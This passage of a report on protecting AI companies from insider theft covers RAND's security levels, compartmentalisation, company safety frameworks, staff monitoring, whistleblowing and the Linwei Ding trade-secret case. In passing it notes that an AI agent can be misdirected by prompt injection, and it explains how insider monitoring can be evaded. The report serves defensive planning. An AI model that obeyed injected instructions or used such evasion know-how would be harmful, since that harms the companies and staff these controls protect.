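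The company should also test whether it can remove a supplier's access. Twice a year, it can shut off one supplier's access at a quiet time and then try the old logins, keys and connections. Some will probably still work, because closing a person's account does not always cancel the permissions they gave to an application. The test also shows whether the company can manage without the supplier for a few days. If it can't, managers will hesitate to cut the supplier off in an emergency, and the company may need to pay for a second supplier.

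Few companies can do all this for every supplier, so the full review should go to those that hold research or staff records, perhaps 20 in all. A caterer, for example, needs only a headcount and a list of allergies. A small start-up will not persuade a large software company to rewrite its contract, but it can still decide what to store in the software, which applications to connect to it and when to delete old files.

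## Restricting access and monitoring staff

The more people who can open a secret file, the more likely one of them is to leak it. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. In early 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both companies had given outsiders the weights, and neither leak involved a break-in. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research institute RAND (2024) counts at least one of the two leaks, and arguably both, as the irreversible loss of one of the most capable models of its time. The same problem arises among a company's own staff.

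### Why the number of people matters

Suppose each person with access to a model's weights has a 0.1% chance per year of being compromised, meaning that an outsider recruits, coerces or deceives them, or that they decide to steal the weights. If n people have access and each has probability p of being compromised, they all get through the year safely with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one compromise is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is about 86% for 2,000 people and about 10% for 100.

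The 0.1% is invented, and one of the formula's two simplifying assumptions is that each person's risk is independent of everyone else's. In practice, a recruiter who befriends one researcher may well ask for an introduction to another. If outsiders always compromised people in pairs, each person's risk could still be 0.1%, but the chance of any compromise among 2,000 people would fall to about 63%, and every incident would involve two people. That would weaken a rule requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights, because the two approvers might be friends who were compromised together.

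The formula also applies the same risk to everyone. A company that cuts its access list from 2,000 people to 100 will probably keep its best-known specialists, whom outsiders most want to reach. If each of those 100 people has a 0.5% risk, the chance of at least one compromise is about 39%, not 10%. The cut is still worth making, but it helps less than the formula suggests.

More people often have access than the official list shows. The count should include IT administrators who can reset passwords and anyone who can open a backup. It should also include any AI agent with its own login, because someone who misdirects the agent by prompt injection may get whatever it can open.

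### RAND's five security levels

RAND describes five levels of protection for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. A company at one level should also have all the protections from the levels below.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | What it asks about insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Give people only the access they need and log who uses it |
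| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Insiders are not part of the threat, but the company logs sensitive actions and tracks copies of the weights |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Cut the number of people with access, make copying difficult, require several people's approval and run an insider-threat programme |
| 4 | A state operation with 100 specialists, a year and up to $10 million | Test employees' integrity occasionally, vet investors and ban devices near the weights |
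| 5 | A state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion | Supervise everyone who has access and keep the weights on an isolated network, except those in public use |

A company can meet level 2 without having planned for a dishonest employee. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest remaining risks at that level. Anyone judging a company's security claim should therefore ask whether it has reached level 3, the first level that counts insiders as attackers.

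The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worth it. As a partial answer, RAND suggests that researchers run approved experiments through software that never gives them the weights. This keeps the number of people who could copy them small, even if hundreds work with the model.

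Limiting how much data can leave the computers that hold the weights would also make copying harder. If a model takes up two terabytes and only ten gigabytes can leave each day, a thief would need 200 days to extract it. Ten gigabytes is enough for more than a billion words of ordinary answers, although a very busy chatbot might need more. RAND's experts also disagreed about these limits. Some called them extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and seriously obstruct legitimate work.

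These levels are based on expert judgement, not on tests of which companies resisted which attackers. RAND interviewed 32 people, only two of whom specialised in insider threats. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top two levels. Opinions ranged from the view that level 3 is enough against any attacker to the view that nothing would seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that no company could yet reach level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn that level into detailed requirements for data centres, but building a data centre that meets them would take much more work.

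### Dividing up research knowledge

Limiting outgoing data does not protect a training method that a researcher can explain in a short conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to such methods. Its main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that each person can reach only what their work requires.

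At level 2, compartmentalization is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. Level 3 adds written lists of who belongs to each compartment, code names, separate confidentiality agreements and software that enforces the boundaries. At level 4, separate encryption is supposed to prevent any single insider from obtaining all of the company's methods. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most secret compartments.

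Compartments limit the damage a compromised person can do, but they do not make staff more trustworthy. If 2,000 people work in 20 separate compartments of 100, the chance that at least one person is compromised in a year is still about 86%, though the chance for any particular compartment is only about 10%. A compromised person can give away one project instead of 20. The benefit shrinks quickly if people move between compartments or managers can read everything.

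Internal AI tools can undo the separation between compartments without anyone noticing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant or research agent with broad access may reveal restricted information to someone who could not open the original document. As with calendars, such a tool should search only what the person asking can already read. Training a tool on the contents of several compartments in effect merges them.

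A compartment should also have an end date. According to the same report, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, many methods will lose much of their value within a year or two, while the rules protecting them keep slowing staff down. The head of research could review each compartment every six months and open those that no longer protect anything a rival would want.

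### What the companies have promised

Anthropic's public commitments are unusually explicit about which threats its security does not cover. Its third safety level, ASL-3, is a set of protections for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to say that the ASL-3 security standard does not have to withstand sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

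Anthropic repeated the exclusion in a February 2026 risk report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that stopping state-compromised insiders would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The researcher in the earlier example, whom a foreign official threatened through his parents, would be such an insider. Although the admission is uncomfortable, customers and regulators learn more from it than they would from a general promise of strong security.

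Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models that can automate or greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would log all critical development work and use AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and models. It recommends that the industry go further, with security roughly at RAND's level 4 and controls on every employee and contractor, including the chief executive. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

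GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the reasoning: some of the old commitments only make sense if other companies match them, because otherwise Anthropic might fall behind less careful rivals. This is a stronger argument against pausing development unilaterally than against insider controls, because a company that keeps its model from being stolen also protects its lead. But the controls slow research, and a rival without them moves faster immediately, whereas a theft may never happen.

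OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks, also requires safeguards to withstand malicious people both inside and outside the company, as Delaney and colleagues note. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the security principles in the 2025 version were too general for anyone to judge what level of security they would produce. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after one of its models came close to the threshold for critical hacking ability.

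The other three companies also published frameworks in 2025. Google DeepMind recommended roughly RAND's level 2 for models that could seriously help with weapons or hacking, and up to level 4 for models that could automate AI research. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so a model could meet Google DeepMind's own definition of dangerous without the company recommending defences designed to stop its employees. xAI aimed to stop theft by a "motivated non-state actor", which could include an employee acting alone but not a foreign intelligence service or an employee working for one. Meta planned to restrict its riskiest models to a small number of experts and protect them from theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. It did not specify which attackers this protection should stop.

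Companies often revise these documents (Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026), so customers and investors should check the latest version. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and found that most such efforts were still voluntary. California and New York now require the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it. But Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard, so a company can comply fully even if its framework openly leaves out the threat from state-backed insiders.

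The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to protect against insider threats. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary of how it meets the code. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025.

Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies tell regulators roughly how many employees and contractors can query an internal model, how many can retrain it and how many can access its weights. They would put these figures in a confidential annex, because a public account of insider defences could help a dishonest employee get around them. These numbers would show far more about a company's exposure than a statement that it limits access.

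### Restricted offices and former intelligence officers

On 24 November 2026, the *Financial Times* described what some of the companies were doing, citing a person familiar with each company's plans. OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps its private meeting rooms in a different area from the public ones, according to Constantin. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

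A closed building reduces the number of people who can overhear a conversation, read a whiteboard or hide a recorder. The rule for vice-presidents is useful because it stops people from getting in on rank alone. But the building does little good if people elsewhere in the company can still open the lab's documents, and it doesn't protect against the people who work inside. It may also cut the lab off from colleagues whose help it needs.

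The same report adds to what was known about the companies' recruitment from intelligence agencies. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and former National Security Agency director Paul Nakasone sits on its board. Anthropic's recruits from the intelligence community monitor its staff. Anthropic also has a national security advisory council, whose members include former CIA deputy director David Cohen.

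Former intelligence officers know how foreign services recruit and may know whom to call in government, but their habits may suit a company less well. An intelligence agency can require its staff to report foreign friends and take lie-detector tests, and staff accept those conditions when they join. Most researchers at AI companies have not agreed to such conditions, and many are foreign citizens. A former officer who treats every foreign contact as a warning sign could soon lose the researchers' cooperation, so someone with experience of employment law and research should help design the monitoring programme.

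### How monitoring finds unusual behaviour

Monitoring software usually learns what each person normally does and raises an alert when something changes. For example, it might flag an engineer who usually opens about 30 documents a week but opens 900 in one evening, many from a project they left a year ago. The engineer may be stealing the documents or preparing for a performance review. Other systems track confidential files by their labels and raise an alert if somebody copies one to a removable drive or a personal account.

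Some methods produce fewer mistakes. A company can create a decoy file that nobody has any reason to open, so that almost any access should be questioned. It can also give slightly different versions of a document to different people and compare a leaked passage with each version. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place this "canary trap" at level 4, along with compulsory holidays, during which a colleague takes over the person's work and may notice something strange. But staff who learn that some documents contain deliberate errors may stop trusting other documents.

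Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when real cases are rare. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, of whom five are stealing secrets, and uses a test that catches 90% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would catch four or five thieves and flag about 50 innocent people, so about one flagged person in 12 would be a thief. If the company ran the test every week and each run made new mistakes, it would raise about 2,600 false alarms a year.

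A second check helps if it uses different evidence. Suppose that before anyone contacts the flagged people, an analyst checks whether each had a work reason for the access. If this clears 90% of the innocent and still catches 90% of the thieves, about four real cases and five false ones remain, few enough for a small team to examine carefully. Running similar software over the same access log would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

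Restricting access also makes monitoring easier. If only 200 people can reach the most valuable files, the company can monitor them most closely, and a test that wrongly flags 1% of people will raise about two false alarms per check. Staff who can't reach those files may still steal something else, but the company can use a less sensitive test on them.

Monitoring can also miss thieves. An insider who copies a few pages a day, all from their own project, may never depart from their usual pattern. Some companies collect evidence that nobody examines in time, and it took Google many months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads. Delaney and colleagues' proposals on insider threats go beyond what companies now report doing. Outsiders can't tell how well a company's monitoring works without figures for real cases and false alarms.

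### Slower research and lost trust

If 300 researchers each lose 20 minutes a day waiting for permissions, the company loses the work of about 12 people. Other losses are harder to see and may be larger. One team may repeat an experiment that failed in another compartment, or never hear the idea that would have solved its problem. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions to become noticeable at level 3 and to change how a company operates at levels 4 and 5. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that the highest levels have large drawbacks and that strong security has real benefits, but disagreed about whether the benefits justify the drawbacks for a particular company.

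Companies can reduce some of these drawbacks by approving routine requests within an hour, granting access automatically for the length of a project, and letting a few senior researchers read across compartments to catch duplicated work. Those researchers become very attractive targets and need closer protection. A company should measure how long its staff wait for access, because a two-day wait will tempt people to share files informally.

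Monitoring AI models costs money too. OpenAI's new monitoring adds a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin.

Staff may also stop trusting an employer that watches them. RAND's level 3 includes telling employees that the company monitors their use of the weights, which may deter theft and is fairer than secret surveillance. The company should say what it records, who can read it and when it deletes it. It should monitor access to valuable files closely but leave private messages, family life and personal phones alone. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list much more intrusive measures, including reports on relationships and reviews of social media posts. These are justified only if a company has very valuable secrets and faces a credible threat from a state, and employment or privacy law may forbid some of them.

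Foreign staff are likely to suffer most from badly designed alerts. They may log in at odd hours while visiting their parents, or connect from a country that the software classes as risky. Removing nationality from the software does not solve this, because travel and login times can act as proxies for it. The company should count its false alarms by group. If foreign staff make up 30% of the workforce but 60% of the people wrongly flagged, a foreign employee is 3.5 times as likely as other employees to be wrongly flagged. An alert should be triggered by what somebody did with a particular file, and the first question they are asked should be easy to answer, such as whether they had moved to a new project.

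### Protecting people who report safety problems

An employee preparing to report that a model is unsafe may look much like a thief. They read test results from outside their team, save copies in case somebody changes the originals, and talk to a lawyer. Monitoring software will probably flag them. Even if the security team does nothing wrong, colleagues who know about the monitoring may stay silent.

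Some companies have given their staff grounds for this fear. In May 2024, after press reports, OpenAI released former employees from exit agreements under which they could have lost their vested shares for criticising the company. OpenAI said it had never enforced this term. Confidentiality agreements for each secret compartment could also stop people from speaking up, unless the agreements clearly allow reports to the authorities.

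California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Contractors, and engineers on other teams who discover a problem by chance, may have to rely on other laws.

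California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Federal trade secret law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. Anthropic's staff gained a further protection when the company's shares began trading in November 2026, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. The EU's AI Act extends EU whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

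None of these laws gives general permission to send confidential files to a journalist. They also don't protect someone who believes a lawful decision is dangerous but whose job isn't covered by California's act, or who lacks evidence of the kind of danger the act requires. A company can close much of this gap by protecting anyone who works for it and reports a safety concern in good faith through its own channel. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at level 2, before the heavier monitoring of level 3. This order is sensible because people who trust an official channel have less reason to leak.

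An outside law firm or an independent director should run the reporting channel on systems that the company's security team can't search. Monitoring software should ignore visits to the channel's website and to regulators' websites. The person reporting should be able to name documents instead of copying them, and the law firm can then obtain them with the directors' authority. This preserves the evidence and avoids an alert about a large download.

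Monitoring may flag someone who has already made a whistleblowing report. If the security team had to check whether each suspect was a whistleblower, it would soon learn who the whistleblowers were, so a lawyer outside the team should review every serious case before anyone questions the suspect or searches their files. The lawyer can then stop an investigation that looks like retaliation without revealing whether a report exists.

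A spy could file a false safety report as cover, so a report should not stop an investigation based on separate evidence. If somebody reports a dangerous test result and is also sending model weights to a competitor, the company can protect the report and still investigate the transfer. Different people should handle the report and the transfer, and the company should judge each separately.

### What governments provide and restrict

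Gekker and colleagues argue that some states pose too great a threat for any AI company to handle alone. They want governments to share classified intelligence with the companies and to help pay for protections that make no commercial sense for one firm. The experts they surveyed gave top priority to a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI.

A specific warning can be more useful than a lot of monitoring. Suppose the FBI tells a company that a foreign service has recruited one person in a team of 40, and the company applies the test from the earlier example to that team. A flagged person would be the recruit about 70% of the time, compared with about 8% when the company tested all 5,000 staff. But a warning may be wrong, or too vague to act on. If the evidence is secret, the employee can't respond to it, so a company should treat a warning as a reason to look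 for its own evidence, not as grounds for dismissing someone.

The United States already provides some help. When the U.S. Department of Justice announced the arrest in the OpenAI recording case, FBI director Kash Patel described protecting this technology as one of the bureau's highest counterintelligence priorities. The FBI had worked with OpenAI after the company found the device, but it is much less clear how often the bureau warns companies before an incident.

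The White House has also set up new arrangements that may or may not improve this. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration presented an executive order and an agreement with the industry in late September 2026, and that Vice President JD Vance praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Days later, President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (Gulf News, 2026) describes it as a team of four. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

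Chang (2026) reports in *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* that Trump told the Force to coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead and to protect Americans' interests. In his announcement, he did not promise companies threat briefings, help with vetting or money for security. Clayton's other job gives him authority to coordinate the agencies that hold the relevant intelligence, so the Force could speed up warnings. Before counting on this help, a company should ask whom to call and how quickly it can expect an answer.

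China has reportedly restricted travel by some of its AI researchers. In early 2025, news outlets reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets or that American authorities would detain them. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand over their passports. These reports relied largely on unnamed sources and do not show how many researchers the restrictions affect or whether they still apply.

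Travel limits have been proposed outside China too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include strict policies on foreign travel at level 4, and travel restrictions and on-site living quarters at level 5. But an American researcher who dislikes an employer's travel policy can change jobs, which may not help someone whose government keeps them in the country.

Keeping researchers from travelling abroad makes it harder for a foreign service to approach them at a conference or threaten them at a border, but someone posing as a recruiter can still contact them online. The researchers also lose conversations with foreign colleagues, which help much research advance, and the restrictions may lead talented people to emigrate before they become important enough to restrict. For most trips, a company can get much of the protection by lending a clean laptop, briefing the traveller and agreeing beforehand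 which subjects to avoid. It could reserve a travel ban for the few people whose knowledge would do exceptional damage if a rival obtained it, tell them about the ban before they accept the job, and lift it when that knowledge goes out of date.

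## Investigating a suspected insider and deciding what to disclose

A company that suspects an insider has to find out what happened before the evidence disappears, while allowing that the person may have done nothing wrong. The case of Linwei Ding, who stole trade secrets from Google, is the best documented example in the AI industry. Prosecutors published a detailed chronology, both sides argued over it at an 11-day trial, and the judge later overturned half of the verdict.

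### What Ding did and what Google knew

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, so he had permission to open much of what he later took. The dates below were allegations in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). A jury later convicted him on every count, but the verdict does not confirm every detail in the indictment.

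| Date | What Ding did | What Google knew |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023 | Uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account | Nothing, although its network kept a record |
| June 2022 | Received an offer to be chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, for about $14,800 a month | Nothing; he never told Google about Rongshu |
| 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 | Stayed in China and met investors for Rongshu | Nothing about the meetings |
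| By 30 May 2023 | Founded Zhisuan, his own Chinese AI company, and became its chief executive | Nothing; he never told Google about Zhisuan |
| 24 November 2023 | Pitched Zhisuan to investors in Beijing | Nothing until 29 December |
| 2 December 2023 | Uploaded more files from China, to a second account | Detected the upload within six days |
| 8 December 2023 | Told an investigator he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted all copies | Nothing about the earlier files |
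| 26 December 2023 | Resigned, having already booked a one-way flight to Beijing | Only that he was leaving |

Google learned of the Beijing pitch on 29 December 2023. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads, which had begun 19 months earlier. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

He took designs for Google's AI chips and network cards, and for the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. The charges did not mention model weights. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's full count as 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said that 105 of the documents were trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

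### The verdict and what remains of it

On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. His lawyers had argued that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the files, and that the files were not legally secret because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and Google labelled its documents inconsistently. A company with weaker controls than Google's might lose the argument over secrecy, which is another reason to keep access lists short.

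On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He reasoned that the theft prosecutors had put to the jury was complete by spring 2023, while the evidence that Ding hoped to work with Chinese state bodies dated from that autumn. Chhabria wrote that even this evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026). None of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government.

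Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to a year less a day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller puts the fine at $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts it at $25,000. Ding is appealing.

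### The chances that Google missed

Google logged file transfers, limited network access for staff in China, and could raise an alert if somebody's badge and login were used in two distant places. *Malicious Insider Threat to Strategic Enterprises*, a commentary by the security vendor SentinelOne, argues that fairly unsophisticated techniques still got past these controls.

The uploads averaged about 25 documents a week, which may not look strange in any single week, but a running total for each person would have looked much stranger by the end of the year. The total should count everything that people with sensitive access send to personal accounts, because a filter may not recognise a confidential file once its form has changed.

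Many employees make long visits to their families, so Ding's five months in China were not suspicious in themselves. But if Google had asked everyone in his kind of role to declare outside jobs each year, he would have had to disclose his job at Rongshu or lie about it. In April 2023, Rongshu's chief executive was telling investors that Ding was its chief technology officer. Google also took five weeks to learn of a pitch that Ding gave to a conference audience.

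On 4, 6 and 8 December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office door to make it look as though he was at work. Bloomberg Law reported that the colleague was a former intern of Ding's. Google reviewed the camera footage on 29 December. If someone had checked it on the 8th, while an investigator was questioning Ding about his uploads, his explanation would have seemed much less convincing.

The most damaging mistake was probably to rely on that explanation without searching his earlier history. Google found the older uploads as soon as it looked. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* states that he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he signed the statement that he had deleted everything. Cutting off his Google login on 8 December would not have prevented this, because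 the files were already in his personal account. If Google had searched his history that day, it could have brought in the FBI before the download.

All this is easier to see in hindsight. On 8 December, the investigator knew of one recent upload and a motive that many honest people share, and the employee had said he had no intention of leaving.

### The order of a response

A company should plan its response before it has a suspect. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked plans for responding to incidents third among the most cost-effective improvements in AI security. A plan could have seven steps, the first three of which belong on the same day:

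1. Preserve the evidence. Copy access logs, work email, badge records and camera footage before automatic deletion removes them, and write down who handles each copy so that a court can trust it. Leave the suspect's laptop to a specialist, because just switching it on changes files.
2. Limit access quietly. Take away the most valuable files first, in a way that has an ordinary explanation, such as a permissions review for the whole team. Tell as few people as possible.
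3. Involve lawyers. They can say what the company may lawfully search, and may be able to keep the investigators' notes confidential in later litigation. A lawyer outside the security team should check whether the suspect has reported a safety problem.
4. Call the authorities if there are signs of a crime, and immediately if someone may be in danger or about to leave the country. The FBI can get a warrant for a home or a personal account, which a company cannot. The company then loses some control over timing, and may have to discuss its secrets in court, though judges can restrict who sees them.
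5. Assess the loss. List what the person copied, not everything they could have opened. Then ask what a competitor could do with each item and for how long it will stay useful. A password can be replaced within minutes, but a chip design can't.
6. Tell those affected. Customers, staff or partners may need to act, and they should hear it from the company before they read it in the news.
7. Correct the weakness. Dismissing the thief does nothing about a system that records uploads for a year without anyone looking at them.

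### Whether to keep watching

A company that cuts off a suspect's access at once limits further losses but may never learn who else was involved or where the files went. It may find out by waiting, but the suspect may take more in the meantime.

If a suspect has a 2% chance each day of taking something seriously damaging, the chance is about 18% over ten days of watching and about 35% over three weeks. The risk falls sharply if the company has already cut off the suspect's access to the most valuable files, so watching usually makes sense only after that. It also requires someone to read the logs as they come in, a clear question that more time could answer, and an end date.

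OpenAI had good reason to wait after it found the hidden recorder, because it didn't yet know whose it was, and a recorder in a room that nobody uses for sensitive meetings can do little harm. Google, by contrast, already had a suspect. Its questioning alerted Ding to the investigation, yet it left his network access in place for three more weeks. Once a suspect knows about an investigation, a company has little to gain from leaving their access open.

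The company should cut access immediately if the person could destroy systems, is about to travel, or has more access than the security team can monitor. It can call this a paid suspension and state in writing that the suspension is not a finding of guilt.

### Fairness to the suspect

Many suspects will be innocent. In the previous section's monitoring example, nine people remained after two separate checks, five of whom had done nothing wrong. The presumption of innocence binds criminal courts, not employers, but an employer that ignores it will regularly punish innocent people.

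Before the interview, the investigator should write down possible innocent explanations and how to test each one. Someone who saved files to a personal account may have been preparing for a performance review or working around a broken laptop. A manager can check whether a review was due, and the IT team can check whether the laptop was faulty. Ding gave an explanation of this kind, and the right response was to test it against his upload history. The person should hear the specific concern, have time to answer, and be able to bring an adviser. Someone other than the investigator should then decide the outcome.

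A wrong accusation can do lasting harm even if the authorities withdraw it. In 2015, FBI agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University in Philadelphia, on charges of sharing a restricted American device design with China. Prosecutors dropped the case four months later, after other scientists explained that the drawings showed a different device. By then Xi had lost his post as department head and had faced decades in prison. A company is at least as likely as the FBI to misread technical material, so it should ask an expert from outside the suspect's team what the files are.

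Nationality came up repeatedly in Ding's case. Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a list of the outlet's reports on the case, notes that in April 2025 Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it involved another country. In June 2026, he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. His 2025 remark raises the question of whether prosecutors would have added the espionage charges, which later failed, against someone with a start-up in France, though it is not evidence that Ding was innocent of theft.

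If the investigation clears someone, the company should tell them so in writing, restore their access and projects, and correct what it told colleagues. It should also remove any record of the suspicion from their personnel file, or they may look like a repeat suspect when the next alert comes.

### Espionage, theft and civil claims

US federal law treats economic espionage and trade-secret theft as separate crimes. For economic espionage, prosecutors must prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, its agent or a body it substantially controls. The maximum is 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine per count. For ordinary theft, they must prove that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner and intended or knew that the theft would harm the owner. The maximum is 10 years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

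Before the trial, Chhabria ruled that the espionage law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, Courthouse News reports. But prosecutors still have to prove what the thief intended at the time. They had an easier task against Walter Liew, a California businessman who sold DuPont's trade secrets to Chinese state-owned companies. An appeals court upheld the convictions in his case, the first by a federal jury under the 1996 espionage law, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017). A sale to a state-owned company is direct evidence that the thief knew who would benefit. Intent is harder to prove when the evidence is a Chinese start-up, which is not part of the state, and a slide praising Beijing's AI policy, which may be only a sales pitch.

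Maximum penalties are a poor guide to likely sentences. Ding received just under a year for seven counts of theft. The U.S. Department of Justice announced that Chenguang Gong, an engineer who pleaded guilty to one count, received 46 months. Gong had taken technology for detecting missile launches, which may explain much of the difference.

The government can also impose sanctions without a conviction or any other court finding. In October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus (a start-up programme), and three bodies connected to MiraclePlus. The department used a 2023 law aimed at foreigners who take part in or benefit from major thefts of American trade secrets, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law had gone unused until that February, when the department applied it to a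 Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). VOA Chinese still described Ding as a convicted economic spy, although the judge had acquitted him of that charge two months earlier.

A company that wants its files back quickly will often do better with a civil suit. It doesn't have to wait for a prosecutor, and it only has to show that the theft is more likely than not. Within days, a judge can order the defendant to return the files or stop using them, and can later award damages. But the company pays for the case, and the defendant can demand evidence about how well the company protected its secrets. California, where many AI companies are based, refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a company there can usually sue over the stolen information but not over the employee's new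 job.

### xAI, Xuechen Li and OpenAI

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok models to bring to OpenAI. *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that, according to the complaint, he resigned three days after selling shares worth about $7 million. xAI also claims that he admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with his criminal lawyer present. A signed admission would be strong evidence, but this account of it comes from xAI.

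A demand letter gives a suspected insider a chance to return files, but also a chance to hide them. xAI's complaint, quoted in PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology*, alleges that Li changed the passwords to important accounts after he received the company's demand letter, then said he couldn't remember the new ones. Lawyers who fear that a suspect will hide files can ask a judge for an order before sending a letter.

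xAI got one on 2 September. In its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), the federal court in San Francisco restrained Li for the time being and let xAI begin gathering evidence early, though it modified the terms. Li's lawyer had accepted that an order was coming but worried that parts of it could force him to incriminate himself, because he also faced a criminal investigation, Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports. A company that pursues both routes may find that the suspect stops answering questions in the civil case.

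xAI then sued OpenAI too, and lost. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI pointed to eight employees who had moved to OpenAI but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself. She dismissed a revised version on 15 June and did not allow another attempt. According to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), she found that xAI had failed to show that OpenAI got Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have. Asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, she ruled, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

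Lin's ruling did not settle whether Li took anything. xAI's claim against him is a separate case, which no court appears to have decided. Rivals have reasons to sue that have little to do with lost files, such as discouraging other staff from leaving, so a rival's complaint deserves more caution than an indictment.

### The intrusion that OpenAI kept private

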